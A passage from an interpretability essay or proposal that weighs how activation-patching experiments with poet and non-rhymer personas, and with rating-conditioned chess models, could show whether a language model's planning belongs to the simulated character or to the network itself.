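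Running the same test on a general language model would bring back the problems that come with using prompts. The researcher would have to show that "you are rated 1000" weakens the model's play, try several wordings, and include a placebo prompt that attaches the number to something else, such as the price of the board. The moves already played are another confound. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) found that a model trained on game records estimates the players' skill from their moves. A record of strong play could therefore contradict a prompt that describes a beginner, so the researcher would need to test both ratings on the same position with the same move history.

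### What each outcome would mean

Suppose the line break favours "rabbit" after the poet prompt and "cupboard" after the non-rhymer prompt, and patching confirms that both words affect the ending. This would show that the plan depends on who is speaking, but not that the speaker is the one planning. The result fits the view that plans belong to characters, with the poet planning a rhyme and the non-rhymer not. It also fits a network that only predicts text, which would need a different target for each speaker because their lines end in different words. Similarly, Maia was trained to predict human moves and its computation changes with the rating, but this gives no reason to think that it contains a separate player for each rating.

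Suppose the line break favours "rabbit" under both prompts, although the non-rhymer ends with "cupboard". Someone who believes in a single planner behind all the characters could argue that the network settles on the good rhyme and then spoils it to stay in character. A defender of the characters could reply that a person who is bad at rhyming may still be aiming for a rhyme. The result could also come from the first line, which is the same in both runs. Ma and Rui warn that a line break which attends strongly to the rhyme word will encode the rhyme whether or not anything later uses it. If the patch in step 5 changes the poet's ending but not the non-rhymer's, the non-rhymer's "rabbit" was probably encoded in this way but not used. If it changes neither, the measure may be too insensitive to compare the two.

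Patching between personas could show where the difference lies. If copying the line-break activation from the poet's run into the non-rhymer's run makes the non-rhymer rhyme, then much of the difference between the speakers passes through that activation, and the network can use it in the same way for both. That result would fit either view, since the same weights produce both characters. A failed transfer would be harder to interpret, because the model can still attend to the persona prompt at every later token, and the instruction not to rhyme could override a plan that transferred successfully.

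Changing the speaker at the line break would be a better test of whose plan it is. The prompt could include a stage direction that the poet writes the first line and the non-rhymer the second. If the non-rhymer's ending is already active at the end of the poet's line, and patching shows that it affects the second line, the network has selected a word for a character who has not started speaking. It would be hard to call that word the poet's plan, though one could argue that the network had already begun to simulate the non-rhymer. The result would not show that the network has aims of its own, because the pure simulator that Beckmann and Butlin discuss could also hold a target word for the next line.
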